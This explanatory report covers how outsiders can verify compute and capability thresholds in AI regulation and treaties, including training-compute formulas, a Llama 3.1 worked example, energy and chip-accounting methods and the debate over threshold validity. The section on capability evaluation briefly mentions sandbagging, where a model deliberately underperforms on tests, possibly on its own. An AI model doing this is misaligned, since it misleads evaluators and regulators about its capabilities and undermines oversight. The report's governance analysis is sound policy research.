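# External verification of compute and capability triggers in AI regulation and treaties

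## What are compute and capability triggers?

Laws and proposed treaties on advanced artificial intelligence need a rule for which models they cover. Under a compute trigger, obligations begin when the computation used to train a model, or the size of a computing cluster, exceeds a stated number. Under a capability trigger, they begin when someone finds that a model can do specified things, such as give expert help with a biological weapon or attack computer networks without human guidance. The European Union and California have written triggers into law, the US federal government had them for a little over a year, and drafters of international agreements have adopted the idea. With either kind, someone other than the developer must be able to tell when a model has met the trigger.

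### Training compute

To train a model, a developer runs data through a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and changes them a little at a time until the output improves. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Most of them act on numbers in floating-point notation, so the usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP/s measures how many of these operations hardware performs per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale et al.) likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s is then the car's speed.

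Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use Nvidia's A100 as an example, a chip rated at 312 trillion operations a second. At that rate, one chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Ten thousand chips would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in EU law, and about a year to reach 10^26, the threshold in California's. Real training runs take longer because chips in use achieve only a share of their rated speed (their utilisation).

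Legislators care about this count because it correlates with risk and cost. Researchers have found that more training compute goes with lower prediction error, a pattern described by scaling laws. Lower error tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. None of these three links is tight, and Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute also correlates with the cost of training. They estimated in 2024 that a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, excluding staff and experiments. A high threshold therefore spares universities and small firms.

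There is less agreement on what to count than on the unit. The EU counts everything meant to improve a model before release, which according to the European Commission's *Recital 111* includes pre-training (the main run), fine-tuning (later rounds of training on the finished base) and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training. They argued that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and that downstream firms repeat it so often that re-measuring each time would be impractical. That argument became less convincing a year later, when *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that Heim co-wrote, found that the phases of training were blurring together and that the link between pre-training compute and capability was weakening. The study proposed counting all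 computation that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's parameters, with specific exclusions. Two honest developers using different definitions could thus report different totals for identical work, and an outside checker has to know this before accusing either of misreporting.

### Capability evaluation

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. Pistillo and colleagues distinguish two main types. In benchmarking, the tester gives the model a fixed set of problems and scores its answers. In red-teaming, people probe the model for flaws, for instance by writing prompts to get around its safeguards. The result is more like an expert's finding than a measurement. Several AI companies already apply capability triggers to themselves through responsible scaling policies, which tie protective measures to given levels of capability.

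The outcome of a capability test depends heavily on elicitation, the effort made to bring out a model's best performance. Small changes in wording can change a benchmark score, and fine-tuning or access to tools can produce abilities that a simpler test missed. Seeing a model do something therefore shows that it can, but a failure may only mean that the tester prompted it badly. The model may also fail because of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, whether the developer arranged it or the model does it by itself.

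### Triggers in law

The EU AI Act contains both kinds of trigger. It places additional duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", who must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, in the text consolidated at 27 July 2026, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The recital defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown. The legal test is therefore capability, but the Act presumes that a model whose compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities until the provider demonstrates otherwise.

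The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. In the notification, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Under guidelines from July 2025, that argument should rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If the Commission is not convinced, the model stays in the class. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody notified, or one below the threshold, using criteria that include the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. Training compute is also among the criteria, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* reproduces, so even this separate route does not rest on capability tests alone.

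These provisions have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The EU's Digital Omnibus of July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act, but Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* confirms that the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. The Commission can change the 10^25 figure, but the July 2026 text keeps it.

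California's threshold is ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the law applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning and modification. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties. The law describes the catastrophes it is meant to prevent by their outcomes, such as mass casualties and damage above $1 billion, but whether a developer must comply depends on compute and revenue. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, combined the same 10^26 figure with a compute cost above $100 million, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

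New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations for further legislation that include safety standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

The first compute threshold to take effect was in a US federal order, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The order required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of red-teaming. It also had a hardware trigger, which required companies to report the existence and location of any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 FLOP/s, whether or not anyone was training on it. The two thresholds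 were consistent, since a cluster of that size running at full rated speed would pass 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

### The claim that compute is externally verifiable

Much of the case for compute triggers rests on the claim that outsiders can check how much compute a developer uses. Heim and Koessler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, list among the advantages of training compute that it is "externally verifiable" and "measurable before development and deployment". They have in mind verification by the companies that rent chips to most developers, which can see how much a customer uses without seeing the model's architecture or training data. Testing a model's capabilities, by contrast, may require access to sensitive details of the model. They also point out that developers budget large training runs carefully and so can calculate the total compute in advance from the planned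 architecture and the amount of data.

Pistillo and colleagues, most of them at the Institute for Law & AI, make the same argument in a law journal. They say developers can estimate compute before training and others could verify it afterwards, for instance from the chip-hours that cloud companies already use for billing. They consider model evaluations much harder to verify from outside. Evaluators have no agreed method, so competent ones may reach different results, and a small difference could decide whether the law applies. Red-teaming and audits also need far more access than developers have been willing to give. Evaluators can currently establish a capability reliably only once the model exists.

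Both papers qualify the claim. Heim and Koessler write of what would "ideally" be possible, and both papers acknowledge that the industry has no standard method for measuring or reporting compute. Both propose a compute screen, a threshold that selects models for closer examination, backed by capability evaluations, rather than regulation based on compute alone. The papers are not independent evidence, since Heim is an author of both and of the Joint Research Centre study that repeats the claim. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* also describes compute as detectable and quantifiable, but it cites some of the same work.

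### Four questions inside "verifiable"

The Advisory Board defines verification broadly, as one party's ability to attest to another's actions, and adds that self-reporting cannot replace it. In that spirit, external verification means checking a claim with evidence that does not rest only on the word of the party making it. Verification covers at least four different things, and a method can do well on one and badly on the rest.

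One question is whether a declared figure is accurate. Suppose a developer reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. Someone has to be able to find out whether the real total was 2 × 10^25. For a capability trigger, the equivalent of the declared figure is a declared finding, for example that a model gives no meaningful help with weapons.

Erben and colleagues rightly treat completeness as a separate matter. A developer that under-reports a run still gives the regulator a run to examine, while one that says nothing does not. To rule out undeclared runs, the regulator needs to know who has enough chips to conduct one. Cross-checking the numbers in a filing doesn't help with this, and a satellite image of a data centre does little to test those numbers. On the capability side, the equivalent gap would be a model that the developer never submitted for testing, perhaps because it uses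 the model only internally.

Erben and colleagues set out when a developer comes to know how large a training run will be. During infrastructure planning, three to twelve months before the run starts, the estimate is very uncertain. Small trial runs make it more certain two to six weeks before the start, and confidence is high in the last days or weeks, once the developer has committed the hardware. They would place the duty to notify at this last point. The developer learns the final figure only when training ends, typically two to six months after it began. An outsider may learn the same things much later, or not at all.

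Verification also depends on whose consent the checker needs, which might be that of the developer, a cloud company, or the state where the machines are located. Domestic law can compel some of these parties to cooperate, but usually no authority can compel one state to cooperate with another. Evidence that requires a rival's permission is less useful when the rival has something to hide.

### The ladder of evidence

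Sources of evidence can be ordered by how much access to the developer the checker needs. Erben and colleagues survey most of the methods for compute, and the table lists these alongside the corresponding methods for capability.

| Rung | Evidence on compute | Evidence on capability | Whose consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote observation | Satellite images, energy use, announced chip purchases | Reported incidents and other traces of what a model has done | Nobody's |
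| Public use of a released model | Benchmark scores, from which scaling laws allow an inference back to compute | Tests through the public service, or on an open-weight model (one whose parameters are published) | Nobody's beyond the terms of release |
| Records held by third parties | Cloud billing and usage data, customer identity checks, chip sales | Results held by customers or contracted testers | The record-holder's, unless a law compels it |
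| Access granted by the developer | Training documentation, hardware specifications, energy figures | Tests before release, or with safeguards switched off | The developer's, unless a law compels it |
| On-site inspection | Counts of chips, logs kept on the chips | Tests on the developer's own machines | The site operator's and, between states, the host government's |

The rungs are ordered by intrusiveness, and a higher rung does not necessarily give a more reliable answer to every question. The rungs are also not always separate in practice. When a developer owns its data centres, it is its own cloud provider, so the provider's records are the developer's own statements rather than a third party's.

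Whistleblowers do not fit neatly into this order. An employee who is willing to take the risk can disclose internal documents that would otherwise require the developer's permission, or reveal a run that appears in no record. Erben and colleagues list whistleblower protection among the few measures that help against both false and missing declarations. Hardware that reports on its own use would also change the order, because a checker could obtain remotely what now requires a visit. However, the Advisory Board found that experts disagreed about its feasibility, with some expecting production at scale in two years and others considering it impossible.

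## How well can outsiders measure training compute?

Developers and outsiders both calculate training compute rather than measure it directly. They use one of two formulas, with inputs such as the size of the model or the number of chips. The arithmetic is easy, but outsiders depend on the developer for most of the inputs.

### The two formulas

One formula starts from the model and its training data. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it uses every parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass, in which the training software works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token:

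training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), call this the parameter-based approach. It omits some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, which grows with text length, but they find it accurate enough for most purposes.

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, and only these active parameters count toward the first term. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calculates training compute this way for a set of open-weight models. One of them, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP with the active parameters. An outsider who knew only the total size would calculate 4.1 × 10^25, about thirty times too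 high and well over the EU threshold.

The other formula starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × time

Chips training language models usually run at 20% to 60% of their peak rate, because they spend part of their time moving data or waiting for earlier steps to finish. The peak rate depends on the number format. NVIDIA rates its H100 chip at 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit format BF16 and 1,979 trillion in the 8-bit format FP8, so a checker who assumes the wrong format gets an estimate that is off by a factor of two.

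Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware formula for regulation because its inputs are less commercially sensitive. However, chip logs do not show which training technique an operation served, so if the law leaves some kinds of computation out of the total, only the parameter formula can separate them. Logs also become unwieldy at scale. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so they suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster.

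### A worked case: Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 with unusually full documentation, which lets anyone try both formulas. The company's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. Every parameter is active, so:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches the training budget that Meta states in the paper.

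For the hardware formula, the key input is on Meta's model card, which Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* reproduces: 30.84 million H100-hours. Meta trained in BF16. At full rated speed, the chips would have performed:

30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion FLOP/s ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The two results agree if utilisation was about 35%, but Meta reports 38% to 43% for the main configurations. That range would give between 4.2 and 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or 10% to 25% more than the parameter formula gives.

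Part of this gap comes from work that the simple formula omits. Meta did about 5% of the training on texts of 131,000 tokens, and after accounting for text length, Erben and colleagues estimated 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% above the simple estimate. NVIDIA's figures give a similar total. In its instructions for testing this model, NVIDIA lists 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for one training sequence. With 8,192 tokens per sequence, as in NVIDIA's example, 15.6 trillion tokens would take about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. These higher totals raise the implied utilisation to 37% or 38%, close to the bottom of Meta's range. The rest of the gap might come from time that the chips spent reserved but idle, or from later rounds of training if Meta included them in the chip-hours.

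The published figures agree to within about 25% on the crudest comparison and a few per cent on a careful one, but this agreement doesn't show that they are true. Suppose the developer of a similar model wanted to appear below the EU threshold. It could declare 3.9 trillion tokens and 7.7 million chip-hours, a quarter of the real figures in each case. Both formulas would then give about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP at the same 35% utilisation, agreeing as closely as they do for the real figures.

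An expert might still find the filing odd. Meta ran small trials to find the best balance between model size and data for its compute budget, and these pointed to 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. A model of that size trained on only 3.9 trillion tokens would be badly undertrained. But an expert could notice this only because Meta published the model, which lets anyone count its parameters. The developer of a closed model could halve both the declared parameters and the declared tokens, keeping the usual ratio between them.

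The inputs differ a good deal in how far an outsider can check them:

| Input | Value for Llama 3.1 405B | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 405 billion | The exact number, by downloading the model |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | Nothing directly |
| Chip-hours | 30.84 million | Nothing without Meta's records, since Meta trained on its own clusters |
| Peak speed per chip | 989 trillion FLOP/s | The manufacturer's specification |
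| Utilisation | 38% to 43% | What is plausible, from similar runs on similar hardware |

The same model card gives a third figure, greenhouse gas emissions, for three sizes of Llama 3.1, but this may not be separate evidence of energy use. Dividing emissions by chip-hours gives about 0.29 kg per hour for each model. Meta evidently calculated the emissions from the chip-hours, so if the chip-hours were wrong, the emissions would be wrong by the same proportion.

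Erben and colleagues write that comparing a developer's figures with one another makes under-reporting harder but would not detect fraud. To verify the figures directly, the regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware. Without that access, it helps to have a figure from someone other than the developer, such as an electricity supplier's meter readings.

### What electricity use can show

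Electricity use is useful evidence because a large site cannot easily hide its power supply. Suppose an outsider learns that a data centre draws 100 MW. Each H100 uses up to 700 W, and allowing the same amount again for servers, networking and cooling gives about 1.4 kW per chip, so the site would hold about 70,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, they would perform about 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s in total, enough to pass 10^25 FLOP in about four days and California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about six weeks.

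In three months, a common length for a large training run, the site could reach about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP. This figure is a ceiling, because the owner might instead use the site to serve customers or run dozens of small experiments, and the electricity bill could be much the same. The next section covers whether other signals can tell training from other work. The ceiling would rise by half at 60% utilisation, and training in FP8 could roughly double it. Newer chips would also raise it because they do more work per watt, and a developer can link several sites for one run. An outsider who wants a safe upper limit therefore has to assume the most efficient hardware that the owner might have.

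Llama 3.1 405B shows how loose such a ceiling can be. Meta trained it on up to 16,384 chips from a cluster of 24,000. At 1.4 kW each, the chips used would need about 23 MW. Meta had announced the acquisition of 350,000 H100s, more than twenty times the number in the run. An estimate based on all the chips Meta owned would have been far too high, even if it counted them correctly.

The same problem arises with OpenAI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models and hardware, concluded from press reports that most of the company's computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. Under the definition that Erben and colleagues propose, experiments that do not feed into the final model do not count towards its training compute, so even a perfect account of a company's total computing would not reveal the size of any one run.

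Electricity data can show that a training run was below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP if the site could not have performed that much computation in the time available and the developer had no other site. This works for small sites, but the method is of little use for a 100 MW site, which could pass the threshold in less than a week.

### How large the errors are

Erben and colleagues report that the two formulas give similar results when developers disclose all the inputs. When analysts have to guess some inputs, the results typically still agree to within a factor of two. The factor-of-two figure comes from 2022 work by a group led by Jaime Sevilla, who also co-wrote the JRC study, and applies to models about which a fair amount was public.

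With less information, the range widens quickly. GPT-4 reportedly took about 25,000 of NVIDIA's A100 chips to train. An outsider who knew only this would have to estimate the run's length and the chips' utilisation. The JRC study puts the usual length of a large run at two to four months and the usual utilisation at 20% to 60%. Combining the extremes gives a range of 8 × 10^24 to 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Even with the correct type and number of chips, the highest estimate is six times the lowest, and the EU threshold lies between them.

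Erben and colleagues propose a much larger discrepancy as a warning sign: they would treat a more than tenfold difference between a developer's hardware-based and parameter-based totals as evidence of non-compliance. A smaller discrepancy can still be too large for ordinary error. A regulator could ask the developer to explain it, and the study does propose requesting the underlying inputs. If outside estimates can be off by a factor of two, an estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 is compatible with a true figure on either side of the EU's threshold.

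Some disagreements about training compute arise from the counting rule rather than from measurement. Erben and colleagues describe a developer that trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and combines them into a single mixture-of-experts model. Adding the runs gives 10^26 FLOP. They recommend counting only the largest run, which gives 10^25, but concede that developers could use this rule to hide computation. Even with complete records, a checker could not name the right total until the regulator had chosen a rule.

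### Working back from test scores

Erben and colleagues also suggest a method that needs no records. Scaling laws link compute to a model's error, and the error predicts benchmark scores, so a regulator could estimate compute from the scores. They think this could be useful for spot checks, where the regulator would look more closely at a model that performs unusually well for its declared compute.

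Meta's experience shows that benchmark scores can be forecast from training compute. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a forecast in two steps, first from compute to the model's error on the correct answers to a benchmark, then from that error to the share of questions the model answers correctly. Meta fitted the first step to small models trained with at most 10^22 FLOP and extrapolated over four orders of magnitude. The forecast only slightly underestimated the finished model's score on a set of science questions.

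An outsider working backwards from a model's score to its compute has a harder task. Meta trained its small models on the same mix of data as the large one, which an outsider cannot do for somebody else's model. The relation between error and score is also S-shaped. Near the top of the curve, a large increase in compute raises the score only slightly, so a difference of a point or two could correspond to a very wide range of compute. Some training methods also raise scores with little extra computation, which would make a regulator overestimate a model's compute, perhaps badly.

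Inferring compute from capability scores is also circular, because the law uses compute as a proxy for capability. The inferred figure adds no information about capability beyond the scores themselves. The method may help to catch a false declaration, but it does not independently support a compute trigger.

### Estimates for closed models

Most leading developers do not publish the inputs to either formula. Epoch AI keeps a list of models it believes used more than 10^25 FLOP, grades each estimate by precision and explains how it arrived at the number. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, it gave ranges it considered 80% likely to contain the true figure. The estimates below are for models released in 2024 and 2025.

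| Model | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | Basis or grade |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 10^24 to 10^25 | 80% range |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 | 80% range |
| Sora Turbo (OpenAI, video) | 10^24 to 10^26 | 80% range |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 3.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores; low precision |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 3.4 × 10^25, range 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 | Company's remarks on cost; low precision |
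| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26, probably 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | Comparison with earlier models; speculative |

The entry for Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows how little evidence such an estimate may rest on. Outsiders did the calculation, but it depends entirely on a loose remark by Anthropic, which indicated that the model had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At the 2024 price of about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, $20 million to $50 million would buy roughly 3 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's own range is wider than that.

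These estimates are often precise enough to judge whether a model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25. The ranges for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o both begin at or just above that figure, so each model more likely than not exceeded it. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is too imprecise to establish whether the model exceeded California's threshold, since the probable range runs from half the threshold to twice the threshold. The range for Sora Turbo covers two orders of magnitude.

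Even where the range is narrow, Epoch AI may be estimating a different quantity from the one in the law. According to an article it wrote with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI counts pre-training and post-training (the later stages that refine the base model) but not synthetic data generation. The EU's definition includes synthetic data generation. A model could therefore exceed the legal threshold even if Epoch AI's estimate, correct by its own definition, is below it.

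Analysts could only rank the training compute of GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, against that of its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-4.5 very likely used more compute than GPT-5, but calls the exact numbers uncertain. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, earlier GPT releases had each been about a hundred times larger than the last, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training. Extrapolating from OpenAI's earlier releases would therefore have badly overestimated GPT-5's compute.

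### What a correct figure says about capability

Even with exact figures for training compute, a regulator who used them to rank models by capability could get the order wrong. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding, despite using less training compute.

The main reason, in Epoch AI's account, is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and the training software rewards successful attempts. Developers used to use about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. From around September 2024, new methods for training models to reason at length made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's example, a developer that spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could use the new methods to get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. Epoch AI calls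 this tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

Comparisons between related models also suggest that a relatively small amount of additional training compute can greatly improve performance. OpenAI's o1-high scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while GPT-4o scored 48%. On the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, o1-high scored 95% and GPT-4o scored 50%. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, but o1-high may not have been built on GPT-4o, and it also spent longer on each answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a clearer case because its base model is known. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training.

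Distillation also weakens the link between training compute and capability. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student learns more from each operation than it would from ordinary text. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and needed 3% of the compute. Distillation uses compute to train the teacher, generate its outputs, and train the student, but rules usually count only the last. This matters for frontier models too, since Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger one called Behemoth.

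Synthetic data makes training compute even harder to measure. Microsoft's phi-4 learned from text generated by a stronger model, GPT-4o, and Epoch AI puts the cost of generating that text at about 25% of phi-4's pre-training budget. Erben and colleagues point out that a developer may generate ten answers or a hundred and keep only the best, so the same training example can take very different amounts of computation to produce. The finished dataset doesn't show how much was used. They would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data that other models could reuse, because they see this as closer to creating a dataset than to training. This approach is easier to check than the EU's rule, but it leaves out some of the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

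The training total excludes computation after release. A model may give better answers when its user pays for it to reason for longer or make several attempts. Tools can also improve performance without further training, as when Anthropic's Claude Code makes a general model much better at programming by connecting it to files, databases and other software. Erben and colleagues accept that a threshold for developers will miss these improvements, because customers make many of the choices behind them later. They would count the computation used for longer reasoning or repeated attempts only where it forms part of training.

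Developers also steadily reduce the compute needed for a given capability by finding better data and better algorithms. If the requirement falls by a factor r each year, it falls to a tenth after log 10 / log r years. Researchers do not know r well at the frontier, where the necessary experiments are prohibitively expensive, so it is worth trying a range of values. If the requirement falls threefold a year, a capability that first appears at 10^26 FLOP would be available at 10^25 after about 2.1 years. This would take 1.3 years at a sixfold rate and about seven months at a sixtyfold rate. The tenfold saving that Epoch AI attributes to reasoning methods is equivalent to about two years of progress at the threefold rate.

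Accurate verification does not slow this drift. A regulator has to keep lowering the threshold to capture a fixed level of capability. Capturing only the leading models requires raising it, because the compute used for the largest runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, so no single threshold can serve both aims for long.

### Hooker's criticism and the JRC authors' reply

Sara Hooker, as head of Cohere's research lab, Cohere For AI, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. Cohere restated it for policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). She argues that compute is an unreliable guide to capability, and capability an unreliable guide to risk, which also depends on the training data and on how people use the model. In her view, thresholds would therefore burden some large but harmless models and miss smaller, more dangerous ones. They would also give developers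 a reason to stay just under the limit. Cohere develops models and so has an interest in the outcome, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

The primer's most striking evidence, a series of small models that outperformed large ones, proves less than it appears to because it compares models by parameter count, and training compute also depends on the number of training tokens. Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, and Cohere's own Aya 23 8B outperformed the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. But a small model can use more training compute than a large one. In *UberWeb*'s table, Qwen3-8B comes to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, while the 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large used 1.3 × 10^24.

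Cohere also wrote in its July 2024 primer that existing models were unlikely to meet the compute thresholds. That same month, Meta published a training compute figure for Llama 3.1 405B that was almost four times the EU's threshold.

In their point-by-point reply to Hooker, Erben and colleagues agree that the thresholds lack a clear scientific justification and that smaller models will come to match larger ones. They propose that a threshold should only pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time, not mark a particular level of capability, and that an expert body should revise it as the field changes. Hooker also objects that policies ignore technical details such as number formats. Erben and colleagues reply that the hardware formula works for any architecture, and they propose standard rules for the parameter formula.

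This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the thresholds are arbitrary and static. It is weaker on the relationship between compute and capability, because the thresholds pick out the leading models only if those are the models with the most compute. Epoch AI found this had become doubtful. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute, while the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Some of the largest models, including Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform smaller rivals.

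According to the JRC paper, compute-based regulation would fail entirely if developers kept reusing existing base models and improving them with post-training that uses little compute, but there was no sign of this in 2025. A few weeks after GPT-5's release, however, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model, which comes close to such a sign. Epoch expected the effect to be temporary because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total, after which further gains would again require more compute overall. It predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. If Epoch is right, a compute count that includes post-training will regain some of its value for identifying frontier models.

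Erben and colleagues rely on the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold to cover smaller models that turn out to be dangerous. They see this power as a reason not to lower the threshold each time efficiency improves. But to designate such a model, the Commission needs evidence of what it can do or how widely people use it, and neither formula provides that evidence.

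## Can undeclared chips and training runs be detected?

A developer that wants to train a model in secret needs chips, a building and electricity. It needs less of each to reach a lower threshold. One H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days, so dividing a threshold by that number gives the number of H100s needed to reach it in that time. The table again uses 1.4 kW per chip.

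| Training compute | H100s needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP (California's threshold) | 32,500 | 46 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP (the EU's threshold) | 3,250 | 4.6 MW |
| 10^24 FLOP | 325 | 0.5 MW |

A lower threshold is therefore harder to police, because the training site can be smaller and more ordinary buildings resemble it. A developer willing to wait can also use fewer chips: 10,000 H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in just under ten months. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that chips become about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year. At that rate, the power needed for any fixed threshold would fall to a tenth in roughly five years.

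Some treaty proposals set thresholds well below those now in law. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set a strict limit on training compute, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The proposal with the lowest limit would also require monitoring of any cluster of more than about 16 H100s.

### Whose consent each method needs

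*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by the cooperation they require. Five need little or no cooperation from the suspected state: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Arms-control negotiators call such methods national technical means. Three need the state to admit inspectors to data centres, chip factories or AI developers. The last two, chips that report their location and chips that report forbidden uses, depend on agreements about chip design.

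The five methods in the no-consent group differ in how much they depend on the monitored country's cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a satellite can photograph any country without permission, but aircraft need access to its airspace and monitoring electricity requires help from the utility. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a government could instead obtain a rival's grid data through espionage. A domestic regulator can ask the power company for its records or compel it to provide them, so electricity records are much better evidence in domestic enforcement than between rivals.

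### Counting chips

Few companies can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a supply chain in which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to memory. Three firms make that memory, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that a monitor would have to watch. A government with access to these companies' records could follow each new chip from the factory to its buyer.

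Chips that are already in use are harder to account for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with technical annexes, relies mainly on manufacturers' and distributors' sales records from the previous few years. Epoch AI has tried something similar with public information. It counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, a figure that Koopmanschap and Barten use, and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

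Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very loose, because a million chips as fast as an H100 could perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, thirty times California's threshold. To rule out a single hidden run of 10^26 FLOP by accounting alone, the count would have to be accurate to about one chip in 600, or one in 6,000 for the EU's threshold.

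Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI catalogued data centres using permits, company documents and satellite images, but could trace only 15% of the world's chips to specific facilities. It looked only for large sites that public sources could confirm, so a government with investigative powers should do better.

Smuggling complicates chip accounting more than unknown owners do. A sales record names the original buyer, so if that buyer secretly passes the chips on, they still count among the 15.7 million that Epoch AI traced. The number of untraced chips is therefore not a true upper limit unless someone checks that the traced ones are still where they should be. Scher and Thiergart make preventing smuggling a condition of any system that locates chips by inspection. They propose that inspectors count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to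 show that none leave.

Customs records offer a partial check on diverted chips. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for regions that import far more AI chips than their declared data centres need. They also point to Blue Lantern, a US programme that has uncovered violations in arms exports by checking buyers before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. A similar programme for chips would have to detect small quantities, because the 3,250 H100s for a run at the EU's threshold would fill about 400 standard eight-chip servers, which a smuggler could divide among many shipments and buyers.

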